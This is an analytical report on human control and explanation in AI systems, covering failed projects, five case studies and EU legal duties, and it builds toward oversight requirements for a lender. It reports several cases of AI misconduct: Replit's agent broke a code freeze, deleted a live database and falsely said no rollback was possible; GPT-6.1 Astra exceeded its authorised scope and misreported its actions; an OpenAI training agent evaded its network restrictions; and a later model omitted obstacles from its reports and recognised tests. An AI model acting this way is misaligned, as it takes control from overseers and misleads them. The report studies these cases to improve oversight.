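Control is slightly better represented, because the lists include two related factors. One is concern about overreliance, which overlaps with automation bias. The other is loss of human agency and autonomy, which is broader than a lack of controllability because it could describe both an officer who can't stop the system and an applicant who has no say in how the lender judges her. Each factor came up once among the 12 abandoned projects.

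The team that worried about overreliance was building a chatbot to help people apply for public assistance. It also reported concerns about misinformation, changing priorities, no clear definition of success, low adoption in a pilot, and a timeline that was too long. The team that worried about human agency wanted to identify high-risk labour operations, apparently on fishing vessels. It also reported concerns about discrimination and privacy, feedback against building the system, a lack of ground truth, and no way to measure what it was trying to predict.

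Better human control wouldn't have saved the fishing project, because a team can't train a useful model if it can't measure what it wants to predict. The chatbot's case is less clear. Better safeguards against overreliance might have kept it going, or the change in priorities might have ended it anyway. Respondents ticked the factors they thought were relevant, but to tell whether a factor caused a project to fail, we would need to know what would have happened without it.

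The more factors a team reports, the harder it is to tell which ones caused the project to fail. One team abandoned a tool for software engineers while it was still formulating the problem, and reported 15 factors across all six categories. Some of these factors probably led to others, since a project without support from leaders will struggle to get data, and a project without data will take too long. Some may be things that people noticed only after they had decided to stop.

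#### The projects that survived

Studying only failed projects also can't show whether a lack of usable explanations makes failure more likely, however detailed the projects' answers are. Suppose that, of 100 projects, 80 lack usable explanations and 20 have them, and half of each group fails. Then 40 of the 50 failed projects, or 80%, lack explanations, even though explanations make no difference to the failure rate.

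To tell these situations apart, we need to know about the projects that succeeded. Chappidi and Singh collected 23 continuing projects that respondents considered justified, but they don't report which of these had the same problems as the abandoned ones. If 15 of the 23 also had unclear definitions of success, that factor would look much less likely to cause failure than it does from the abandoned projects alone.

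Five projects continued against the respondent's judgment. One system extracted details from leases. The respondent had warned about hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, but the client wanted AI in the product anyway. So a serious flaw doesn't always stop a project, even when someone working on it knows about the flaw. The same is presumably true of missing explanations and controls, and showing that these flaws are serious isn't enough to support Xu and colleagues' claim.

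Self-reports are still useful because they show which reasons people had in mind when they decided, or at least which ones they remember and are willing to give. No public database records that. A better survey would list explainability and controllability separately, describe them concretely ("Could the people using the system see why it gave a result?"), and include the same questions about projects that went well. It would still be a survey of opinions, but its results could contradict the claim.

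### Tools that staff ignore

Neither the repository nor the survey reliably detects systems that an organisation deploys but nobody uses. Journalists have no withdrawal to report, and the team may regard the project as finished. Three of the 12 teams in Chappidi and Singh's survey mentioned low adoption in a pilot, but many tools probably lose their users after the pilot.

In The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, the researcher Upol Ehsan describes an AI system that security analysts hardly used, even though it was accurate and gave technical explanations for its decisions. A technology company had built the system to help the analysts manage firewalls. People often open ports in a firewall and forget to close them, which leaves the network vulnerable as the open ports accumulate. The team's director assumed that the solution was better models and better explanations, and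 hired Ehsan to help.

Ehsan interviewed, surveyed and observed the people involved, and concluded that the algorithm's performance wasn't the problem. An analyst who followed the system's advice could lose her job if the advice was wrong, and analysts had no legitimate way to contest its recommendations, so ignoring the system was the safest thing to do.

So an explanation doesn't guarantee that anyone will use a system. The analysts wanted to know what their colleagues had done with similar recommendations, when and why. Ehsan calls this social transparency, and says that engagement "shot through the roof" once the company had added a version of it. By his account, each analyst felt less exposed because she had a record of other people's decisions to support her own. He doesn't mention a new way to overrule the system, so the case doesn't quite show that a lack of control had kept the analysts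 from using it.

The equivalent at the lender would be a note beside each recommendation, for example that colleagues had overturned four of the last ten similar refusals because of a mistyped income. The note would explain the officers' behaviour rather than the model's, and it might give a hesitant officer the confidence to use a veto she already has.

The story is plausible, and I think it is probably right about the analysts' motives. But it comes from the consultant who devised the remedy, it gives no usage figures, and no comparison group of analysts worked without the new feature. Higher engagement also doesn't mean better firewalls, since the analysts could all be following bad recommendations.

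Experiments can supply the comparison group that these studies lack. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts and offered them the help of an imperfect algorithm. People were more willing to use the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The experimenters decided who could make adjustments, so the difference wasn't just due to keener users ending up with the more flexible tool.

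This is the best evidence here that having some control makes people more willing to use a system, and it supports part of what Xu and colleagues say. But it covers only one kind of failure, in which staff can choose whether to use a system and don't bother. It doesn't show whether such control would have led a risk committee to approve a shelved project, or a court to let a system that had harmed people stay in use.

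The finding about slight adjustments should also worry the lender a little. Suppose officers can move the model's score by up to 5 points, and they start using the model because they like this option. If an applicant's mistyped income has lowered her score by 50 points, the officer still can't correct the refusal. The lender would have solved its adoption problem and would see high usage in its logs, but humans still wouldn't be able to control the system.

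## Five cases of missing control or explanation

Surveys can record what people blame for failed projects, but investigators and judges can study a single project closely enough to ask whether a different design would have changed the result. Three of the five cases concern control: a fatal crash, a deleted database and an AI model that its developer decided not to release. The other two concern explanation, and both went to court. All five became public because something notable happened, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are.

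### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. In the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators reconstruct the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras:

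- 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle.
- Over the next three seconds, the classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each switch discards the record of her earlier positions, so the system keeps predicting that she will stay still or travel along the next lane.
- At 1.2 seconds, the system predicts a collision. It holds off braking for one second and gives the operator no alert.
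- At 0.2 seconds, it sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently.
- At 0.02 seconds, the operator turns the wheel. The car hits the woman at 39 mph.

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber had added the one-second delay because the system sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and braking hard for each of them would have been dangerous. During that second, the system checked the hazard again, and the operator could take over. If limited braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the system wouldn't brake hard to make it less severe.

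This looks like a clear case of missing control. In ISO/IEC's terms, the car accepted instructions, since the operator could take over by braking, steering or pressing a red knob. But it didn't alert her that it had detected an emergency and that she had to respond.

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact could have gained the operator only about a fifth of a second, because she looked up about one second before impact anyway.

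She had been looking down because she was streaming a television show on her phone, which Uber's rules prohibited. She looked towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system.

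The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures to keep them from becoming complacent. Uber had installed cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. Two other contributing factors were the woman's crossing, which the NTSB thought drugs might have influenced, and Arizona's light supervision of testing.

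A second operator might have prevented the crash, mainly because people are less likely to watch television with a colleague beside them. The second operator might not have seen the pedestrian, because that person's job had been to watch a laptop and make notes.

The best evidence about what would have saved the pedestrian is for automatic braking. The Volvo came with collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. With automatic braking on and no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but a British research organisation got broadly similar results on a closed course with a crash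 dummy. In Volvo's simulation, the collision warning came 2.5 seconds before impact. By the NTSB's figures, a driver had to brake by about two seconds before impact to stop in time, so even with that warning the driver would have had only about half a second to react.

The Tempe crash therefore only partly supports the case for human control. Uber relied on a person to do a task that people do badly, gave her no useful warning and didn't check that she was doing it. Better supervision would probably have helped, but a brake that, like an airbag, needed nobody's approval would have been more reliable.

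Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test a week later. The company resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, with two people in each car, Volvo's braking switched on and a top speed of 25 mph. It had also removed the one-second delay, and reported no increase in false alarms at that speed. This suggests that Uber hadn't needed the delay in slow traffic, but doesn't show whether it was needed at 45 mph.

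### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language requests. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and had told it to show him every proposed change before making it. According to SFist (2025), the agent deleted his live production database anyway, and Lemkin said that it then fabricated reports and user data.

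Both of Lemkin's safeguards were instructions to a language model. The agent could still write to the live database, so the freeze worked only as long as the agent followed it. The same would be true if the invented lender told its agent to leave payment plans alone during an audit but didn't remove its permission to edit them. The lender would be relying on the agent to comply, and would learn that the instruction had failed only after the agent ignored it.

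Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the platform was at fault. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, and that this "should never be possible". Developers normally build and test on a separate copy of the database, so that a mistake can't reach the data real users depend on. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases. It also improved its tools for reversing changes and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

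With separate databases, the agent might still have ignored the freeze, but it would almost certainly have destroyed only a test copy. Lemkin complained in a post, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, that Replit hadn't cleanly separated its preview, staging and production environments.

#### The false account of recovery

After the deletion, Lemkin wanted to know whether he could recover the data. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin later tried a rollback, and it worked.

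Replit's platform could therefore undo the damage, but the agent's false answer delayed the rollback. A less persistent customer might have given up and rebuilt the data by hand. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback would reverse database changes. But the guide also said that the rollback affected the "development environment", so a reader could reasonably have doubted whether it covered live data.

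Even after the claim was corrected, California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin had no way to roll back the changes, although it also quoted Masad saying that the company had backups.

The agent also explained its behaviour by saying that it had "panicked". News reports repeated this widely, but it is no better as evidence than the statement about the rollback, because the same agent generated both and nobody had checked either against a record of what happened inside the system. The lender's supervisors should likewise treat their agent's account of a mistake as unverified, and check the ledger or the manual to find out what they can undo.

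Almost everything known about the incident comes from posts by Lemkin and Masad, but they agree on the main facts, and Masad had good reason to dispute them if he could. Lemkin added to the risk by keeping data he cared about within reach of an experiment, though Replit's design made that easy.

The missing control caused serious damage, but it's less clear that any project failed. Lemkin recovered his data and was using Replit again by 19 July, though with less enthusiasm. Replit stayed in business and changed its product, and nobody abandoned or withdrew the system because of the missing control.

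### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the release, without giving a new date, according to a Reuters story relayed in Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

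*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised or for reporting on its work. In tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also didn't always give an accurate account of what it had done.

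Both faults weaken control. A model that exceeds its scope isn't carrying out its instructions, and if a model misreports its actions, its supervisor may not know that she needs to step in.

OpenAI had also been trying to make its models less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at this, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. The lender would face the same problem. If the ledger rejects a change to a due date, an agent that gives up easily stops and leaves the customer waiting. A more persistent agent might look for another way to make the change, even though there may have been a good reason for the rejection.

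#### How much the tests can tell

The news reports give examples of GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour but no failure rates, so it's hard to say how far it fell short of the standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does give a figure for the previous model, from a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra never did so in the test, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards.

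A score of zero on one test doesn't show that a model will stay in scope elsewhere. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out supply-chain attacks in a simulation without the testers' authorisation. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people install.

Some coverage discusses the cancelled release together with an incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI says the agent was a different model. The incident still shows that noticing a problem and stopping it are separate abilities. According to Mint, a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later.

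#### Why OpenAI held it back

OpenAI said it cancelled the release because of poor control, which is more direct evidence than the other cases offer. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time, so it had something to gain from looking cautious. But it had no obvious reason to invent a story about a model that exceeds its authority and misreports its work, since it would have been less embarrassing to say that the model was late or too expensive.

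Later events partly support the explanation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

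The reporting problem remained, however. According to the same system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI may have cared more about scope than reporting, or the omissions may have been milder than those of GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well people can control it in ordinary use.

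### Houston's teacher scores

For several years the Houston Independent School District, in Texas, scored teachers by comparing their pupils' improvement on tests with a statistical model's predictions. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and treated its software as a trade secret. The district could use a low score as a reason to end a teacher's employment. The teachers' union and several teachers sued.

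In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, ruled on the district's request to decide the case in its favour without a trial. He agreed with the district on most points, including that the constitution allows a government to use a blunt measure, so the teachers couldn't win just by showing that the scores were crude. But he let one claim go forward, that the district had denied them due process, the fair procedure the US constitution requires before the government takes away a protected job.

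The teachers couldn't check their scores. The district conceded that a data-entry mistake or an error in the code could make a score wrong. The teachers' expert testified that nobody could challenge a score without the equations, source code and decision rules, and the district didn't rebut this. General material about how the method worked didn't help a teacher who suspected her own score was wrong.

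These teachers needed something different from the short list of reasons that might help the lender's officers. If the lender tells an applicant that her income lowered her score, she can check whether the income figure is right, but not whether the software calculated the score correctly. A Houston teacher facing dismissal needed someone independent to be able to check the calculation.

The district also lacked a practical way to correct mistakes. Each score depended on other teachers' results, so changing one meant rerunning the whole analysis. The district had warned teachers that this would be expensive and could change everyone else's scores. Even if a teacher had somehow proved that her score was wrong, the district might well have left it unchanged. The teachers lacked a means of correction as well as an explanation, though Houston is usually cited as a case about secret algorithms.

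The parties settled in October 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. If teachers had been able to verify and correct their scores, the legal result would probably have been different, because the judge had rejected their other main arguments. That might not have saved the scoring system, though, because the school board had already let the contract with SAS lapse in 2016, a year before the ruling.

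### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

SyRI, whose Dutch name means "system risk indication", was a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. The law let public bodies combine their records on people's work, benefits, taxes, housing, debts and other matters. The system compared the combined data with a risk model and flagged people for possible investigation. A coalition of civil rights groups and two well-known writers sued the Dutch state.

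On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law didn't strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives, partly because the system wasn't transparent or verifiable enough.

The state had refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore had to decide whether the system was lawful without being able to establish how it worked. They couldn't rule out that it discriminated, a serious worry because the authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The law also didn't require anyone to tell people that the system had flagged them, so they had little chance to object.

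The state's argument for secrecy has some merit. If the lender published the exact pattern that triggers its fraud checks, some applicants would use it to avoid the checks. But even if the model is kept from the public, an independent inspector could test it for discrimination in confidence, and a person under investigation could see the data about herself without seeing how much weight each item carried.

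It is uncertain whether explaining the risk model would have saved SyRI. The judges also criticised how much data the law allowed the authorities to combine and how weakly it limited the use of that data. An explanation would have answered the complaint about verification but not these other problems, which the state could have fixed only by building a narrower system.

The government didn't appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. The ruling therefore ended the system much more directly than the Houston ruling ended the teacher scores, but the missing explanation was only one of the court's grounds.

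### Comparing the five

None of the five cases involves staff quietly ignoring a system. In the table, a strong link means that supplying the missing control or explanation would probably have changed the outcome without other major changes. A moderate link means it would have helped, but something else might have produced the same outcome or offered a better remedy.

| Case | What was missing | Type of project failure | Strength of the causal link |
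|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | A timely warning, and supervision of the operator | Withdrawn after harm, though tests resumed elsewhere | Moderate for supervision, weak for the missing alert. Automatic braking was the better-supported remedy. |
| Replit | An enforced freeze, and separate databases | None of the three, since use of the service continued | Strong for the deletion, but no project failure followed |
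| GPT-6.1 Astra | Reliable limits on scope, and accurate reports of actions | Abandoned before use, with a later version released | Strong, though it depends on OpenAI's own account |
| Houston | A way for teachers to verify and correct their scores | Legal defeat on one claim, then a settlement | Strong for the legal result, weak for the end of the scoring |
| SyRI | A risk model that outsiders could check, and notice to the people it flagged | Withdrawn after legal defeat | Moderate, because the judges also objected to the collection and use of data |

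## Deciding and writing down what a system must provide

Uber relied on an instruction to its operator to watch the road, and Jason Lemkin relied on an instruction to Replit's agent to leave his database alone, but nothing enforced either instruction. An organisation is more likely to find such gaps before deployment if it lists everything the system will decide or do, checks what the law demands, and then writes testable requirements.

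### Listing decisions and actions

The list should contain decisions and actions rather than systems, because one system may need several kinds of control. The lender's agent can move a due date or extend a loan by five years, and a rule strict enough for extensions would make date changes too slow. The lender rates each item on its stakes, its speed, how easily someone can reverse it, and how likely anyone is to notice a mistake.

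| Decision or action | Stakes | Time before it takes effect | Can the lender reverse it? | Would anyone notice a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model recommends refusal | High | Hours, until the letters go out | Yes, but only partly once the applicant has the letter | Rarely, since she can't show that she would have repaid |
| Loan model recommends approval | High | Hours | Hardly, once the money is paid out | Yes, but perhaps a year or two later |
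| Agent moves a due date | Low to moderate | Seconds | Yes, until the nightly collection run | Usually, because the customer sees the date |
| Agent extends a loan's term | High | Seconds | Yes, if the old plan is on record | Rarely, because a lower monthly payment hides the extra interest |
| Agent sends a message | Moderate | Seconds | No | Sometimes, if the customer complains |
| Agent turns down a request for a new plan | High | Seconds | Yes, if someone knows about it | Rarely |

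The last row is easy to leave out. A refused request changes nothing in the account, so it won't appear in a log of changes, and the customer may just fall further behind.

The columns affect the design in different ways, so averaging a score for each would be misleading. High stakes justify paying for a person's time. If an action happens too fast for that person to review, the lender has to delay it or set limits beforehand. Road vehicles often can't wait, which is why they have their own rules on handing control back to a driver. If nobody can reverse an action, any check has to happen before it. If mistakes are hard to notice, a veto is of little use until the person holding it can see some evidence.

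By these ratings, a supervisor should approve each extension beforehand, but the system can change due dates immediately as long as she can change them back. The loan officer needs more than a "reject" button, because wrong refusals look just like correct ones.

Engineers shouldn't do the rating alone. A collections clerk is more likely to know that moving a due date by two days can put it before payday and make the payment bounce, which raises the stakes.

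### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, many of which Annex III lists by use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes creditworthiness assessment among those uses, so the loan model is almost certainly high-risk. The agent is harder to classify, because moving a due date isn't a credit assessment but working out what a customer can afford to repay might be.

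Four articles matter most here:

- **Article 13** requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly.
- **Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively.
- **Article 26** requires the deployer to give the job of oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority to do it.
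- **Article 86** lets a person affected by certain decisions ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) lists the abilities overseers need under Article 14: knowing what the system can and can't do, guarding against automation bias, reading its results correctly, rejecting or replacing a result, and shutting the system down. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, adds that a company can't avoid the high-risk class just by putting a person between the system and the decision. According to draft guidelines from the European Commission, that person must be able to overturn the output.

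If the lender buys its model, it depends on the provider for much of the information it needs to comply. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for developers. They warn that a firm building a high-risk system on someone else's language model is responsible for the system's compliance but may not be able to get the technical details it needs. The deployer then struggles to oversee the system, and the people the system assesses are affected too. The lender should therefore ask for this information before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

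#### When the duties apply

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus cites delays with standards and national authorities as the reasons. But Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed, so the lender can't count on another postponement if the standards are late again.

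The Omnibus also relaxed the general duty to train staff in AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems must still meet the stricter competence and training rules in Article 26.

Some systems may be exempt from these duties for much longer. The Act covers a high-risk system that was already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals to the European Union's amending regulation, the date of the first unit decides this for every unit of the same type and model. The lender could buy a loan model in 2029 that its provider first sold in 2026, and the high-risk duties might not apply if the design hadn't changed. Systems intended for public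 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The starting date for Article 86 is less clear, but it still seems to be 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 for everything without a date of its own, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also says that the general date is unchanged.

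The right to an explanation appears to exist already, but applicants may not be able to use it yet, because it covers decisions based on high-risk systems and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. The exemption for older systems may also apply. A court could read these provisions either way. The lender would be wise to prepare explanations now, partly because data protection law may require them anyway.

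### Duties under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract, but people can then still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 also lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

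In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the credit agency's client "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter a contract. The case involved an applicant who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that its clients made the decisions.

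The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't directly settle how the law applies to a lender that runs its own model. But if the loan officers accept 1,998 of the model's 2,000 recommendations, the lender will find it hard to argue that the officers are making the decisions. Baum and Laux say that analyzing who causes what can help frame this legal question but can't settle it.

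In February 2025, the court ruled on explanations in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used the personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be sufficient, but it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

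A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. A similar rule could have helped Houston's teachers and the people flagged by SyRI.

The GDPR's right to information is clearest when a decision is fully automated. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output, so it may help an applicant whose file an officer actually considered. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

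### Involving a person and overseeing effectively

Baum and Laux argue that the law distinguishes a person's presence in a decision from human oversight, though lawyers often treat them as the same. Article 22 of the GDPR is widely read as requiring a person in the loop, without whom there is no decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who can intervene effectively.

The lender could satisfy either without the other. The officer who clicks "approve" 2,000 times a day is part of every decision, but she may not be overseeing anything. (A regulator might well say that she isn't meaningfully involved either.)

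A supervisor who watches the agent with good information and a working veto may oversee it effectively, but when she lets a change go through, the agent has still made that decision without her. Baum and Laux argue that watching without intervening does not causally affect an individual result unless that result needs her approval. If the change is important enough for Article 22 to apply, the customer may still be able to ask for a person to review it.

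Effective oversight is also harder to prove. An inspector can see that the lender has appointed and trained an officer, but Bauer calls such procedures a poor proxy for the ability to override a system when it matters. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Although the clinicians were qualified and looked at the scans themselves, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The lender therefore needs to require checks on whether officers catch the system's errors, as well as on whether they are present.

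#### Standards and California's rules

Standards might eventually supply some of the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been working on standards for the AI Act that include human oversight. In July, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) described the Act's standards as still to come. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

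ISO/IEC's specification on controllability is available now, but it is voluntary and doesn't create that presumption. Its two conditions for control, that the system's state is visible and that the system follows instructions, are still useful for checking a draft.

California's privacy regulator combines involvement and effectiveness in a single test. Its rules on automated decisions apply when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses already using such tools must comply from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules cover lending, although the state's privacy law exempts much of the customer data that financial firms handle under federal law. The test is also useful for systems outside the rules' scope.

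### From a principle to a requirement

The lender now has a list of decisions and a set of legal duties, but a phrase like "effectively overseen" doesn't tell an engineer what to build. Xu and colleagues propose a hierarchy with four levels. For the lender's agent, it might look like this:

- **Design goal:** AI should improve what people can do, and shouldn't harm or replace them.
- **Guiding principle:** People can understand, influence and control the system when necessary.
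- **Design guideline:** A supervisor can reverse any change to a customer's payments before money moves.
- **Product requirement:** A supervisor can restore the old plan with one command, within ten minutes, in every one of 50 trials.

Each level is a means to the one above it, and one item can lead to several below. The lender can therefore use the hierarchy to check a finished list. It may not need a requirement if nobody can say which guideline that requirement serves, and it may also find principles that it has stated but not turned into requirements.

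The lender can still miss requirements if it works only from principles. Reading the eight principles that Xu and colleagues list would not lead anyone to notice that the agent can turn down a request without leaving a record. The list of decisions shows this, so the lender needs to work from both the principles and the decisions.

A hierarchy also doesn't resolve conflicts between principles. Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023) found in *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* that tradeoffs between privacy, security and explainability are a recurring problem in research on AI requirements. For example, someone at the lender has to choose how much to tell applicants about its fraud checks and record the reason.

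#### What the overseer needs

The lender can look for missing requirements using the four conditions for an effective overseer set out by Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024). The overseer needs causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or what follows from it, and epistemic access, meaning suitable knowledge of the situation. She also needs enough self-control to act on her own judgment, and fitting intentions, meaning that she is trying to prevent harm.

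Gaube and colleagues distinguish three of the ways epistemic access can fail. Suppose the model has read a monthly income of 3,200 as 320. The payslip may be missing from the file, so the information isn't available. It may be on page 14, where the officer doesn't notice it. Or she may see both numbers but assume that one of them is weekly. The lender could fix the first problem with a document check, the second with a better screen and the third with a label, so the requirement "the officer shall have access to the file" is too weak.

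Self-control and intentions are hard to write as requirements because they are facts about a person, but the lender chooses an officer's workload and targets. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. If an officer's bonus depends on how many files she closes, the lender rewards her for checking less carefully. The lender can change the bonus, and it can measure how many mistakes officers catch during a normal working day, when tiredness and indifference will affect the result.

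#### Filling in the oversight template

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template, with up to 28 boxes, for describing who oversees a system and how. Its first part covers the task, the AI system, the people using it and the organisation. The rest covers oversight at three levels. Real-time oversight is for stopping or correcting a single output, systemic oversight is for looking for patterns and changing the system, and compliance oversight is for enforcing legal and contractual duties. For each level, whoever fills in the template describes the oversight task, technology, personnel and organisation, and then how people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene.

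Filling in so many boxes is tedious, but an empty one can reveal a gap in supervision. Suppose the lender's agent answers customers around the clock, while its supervisors work from nine to six. In the box for real-time personnel, the lender can't name anyone for the evening. If the agent wrongly doubles a customer's payment at eight that evening, the night's collection run will take the money before any supervisor sees the change.

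Holding evening changes until morning as a fix can also do harm. A customer may have written at eight because she can't afford the payment due that night, and if the lender holds the change, the run will collect under the old plan. It is safer for the run to skip any account with a change that nobody has had a chance to review. The lender then gets some payments a day late, which it can easily afford.

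Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. The researchers report that the template helped in all four cases, but they were testing their own tool, and they don't show that organisations catch more errors after filling it in. It is therefore best used to find gaps.

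#### Specifying an explanation

A requirement for an explanation should state who receives it, what question it answers, what she can do with the answer, and how long she has. The lender's answers differ a great deal:

- The **loan officer** has a few minutes to decide whether the recommendation rests on correct facts, so that she can correct a field or reject it.
- The **refused applicant** has days or weeks to find out what decided her case, so that she can dispute it or apply again.
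- The **supervisor** has until the collection run to see what the agent changed, so that she can restore the old plan.
- The **engineer** may have a month to work out whether the model relies on something it shouldn't, so that she can retrain it.

If nobody can say what the recipient will do with an explanation, the lender probably doesn't need it. The time limit also rules out some designs. An officer with four minutes can't use a 30-page report, though it might suit the engineer. Credit law may add rules about the reasons a lender gives for a refusal.

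### Repairing two bad requirements

Ahmad and colleagues report that requirements for AI systems are often vague because the people writing them can't see how the model works. Some concepts are also hard to define, and they give the example of a pedestrian for a self-driving car. The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 used a system with no provision for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

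Suppose the lender's first draft includes this sentence:

> A human shall remain in the loop for all significant decisions made by the agent.

Two testers could disagree about which decisions are significant. A supervisor who approves everything without looking would satisfy the sentence. So would an instruction telling the agent to ask first, until the day the agent ignored it. To repair the sentence, the lender takes a specific action from its list, says what the supervisor must see, and puts the rule somewhere the agent can't override it:

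> The ledger shall reject any extension of a loan's term by the agent unless a supervisor has approved that extension after seeing the old and new total cost.

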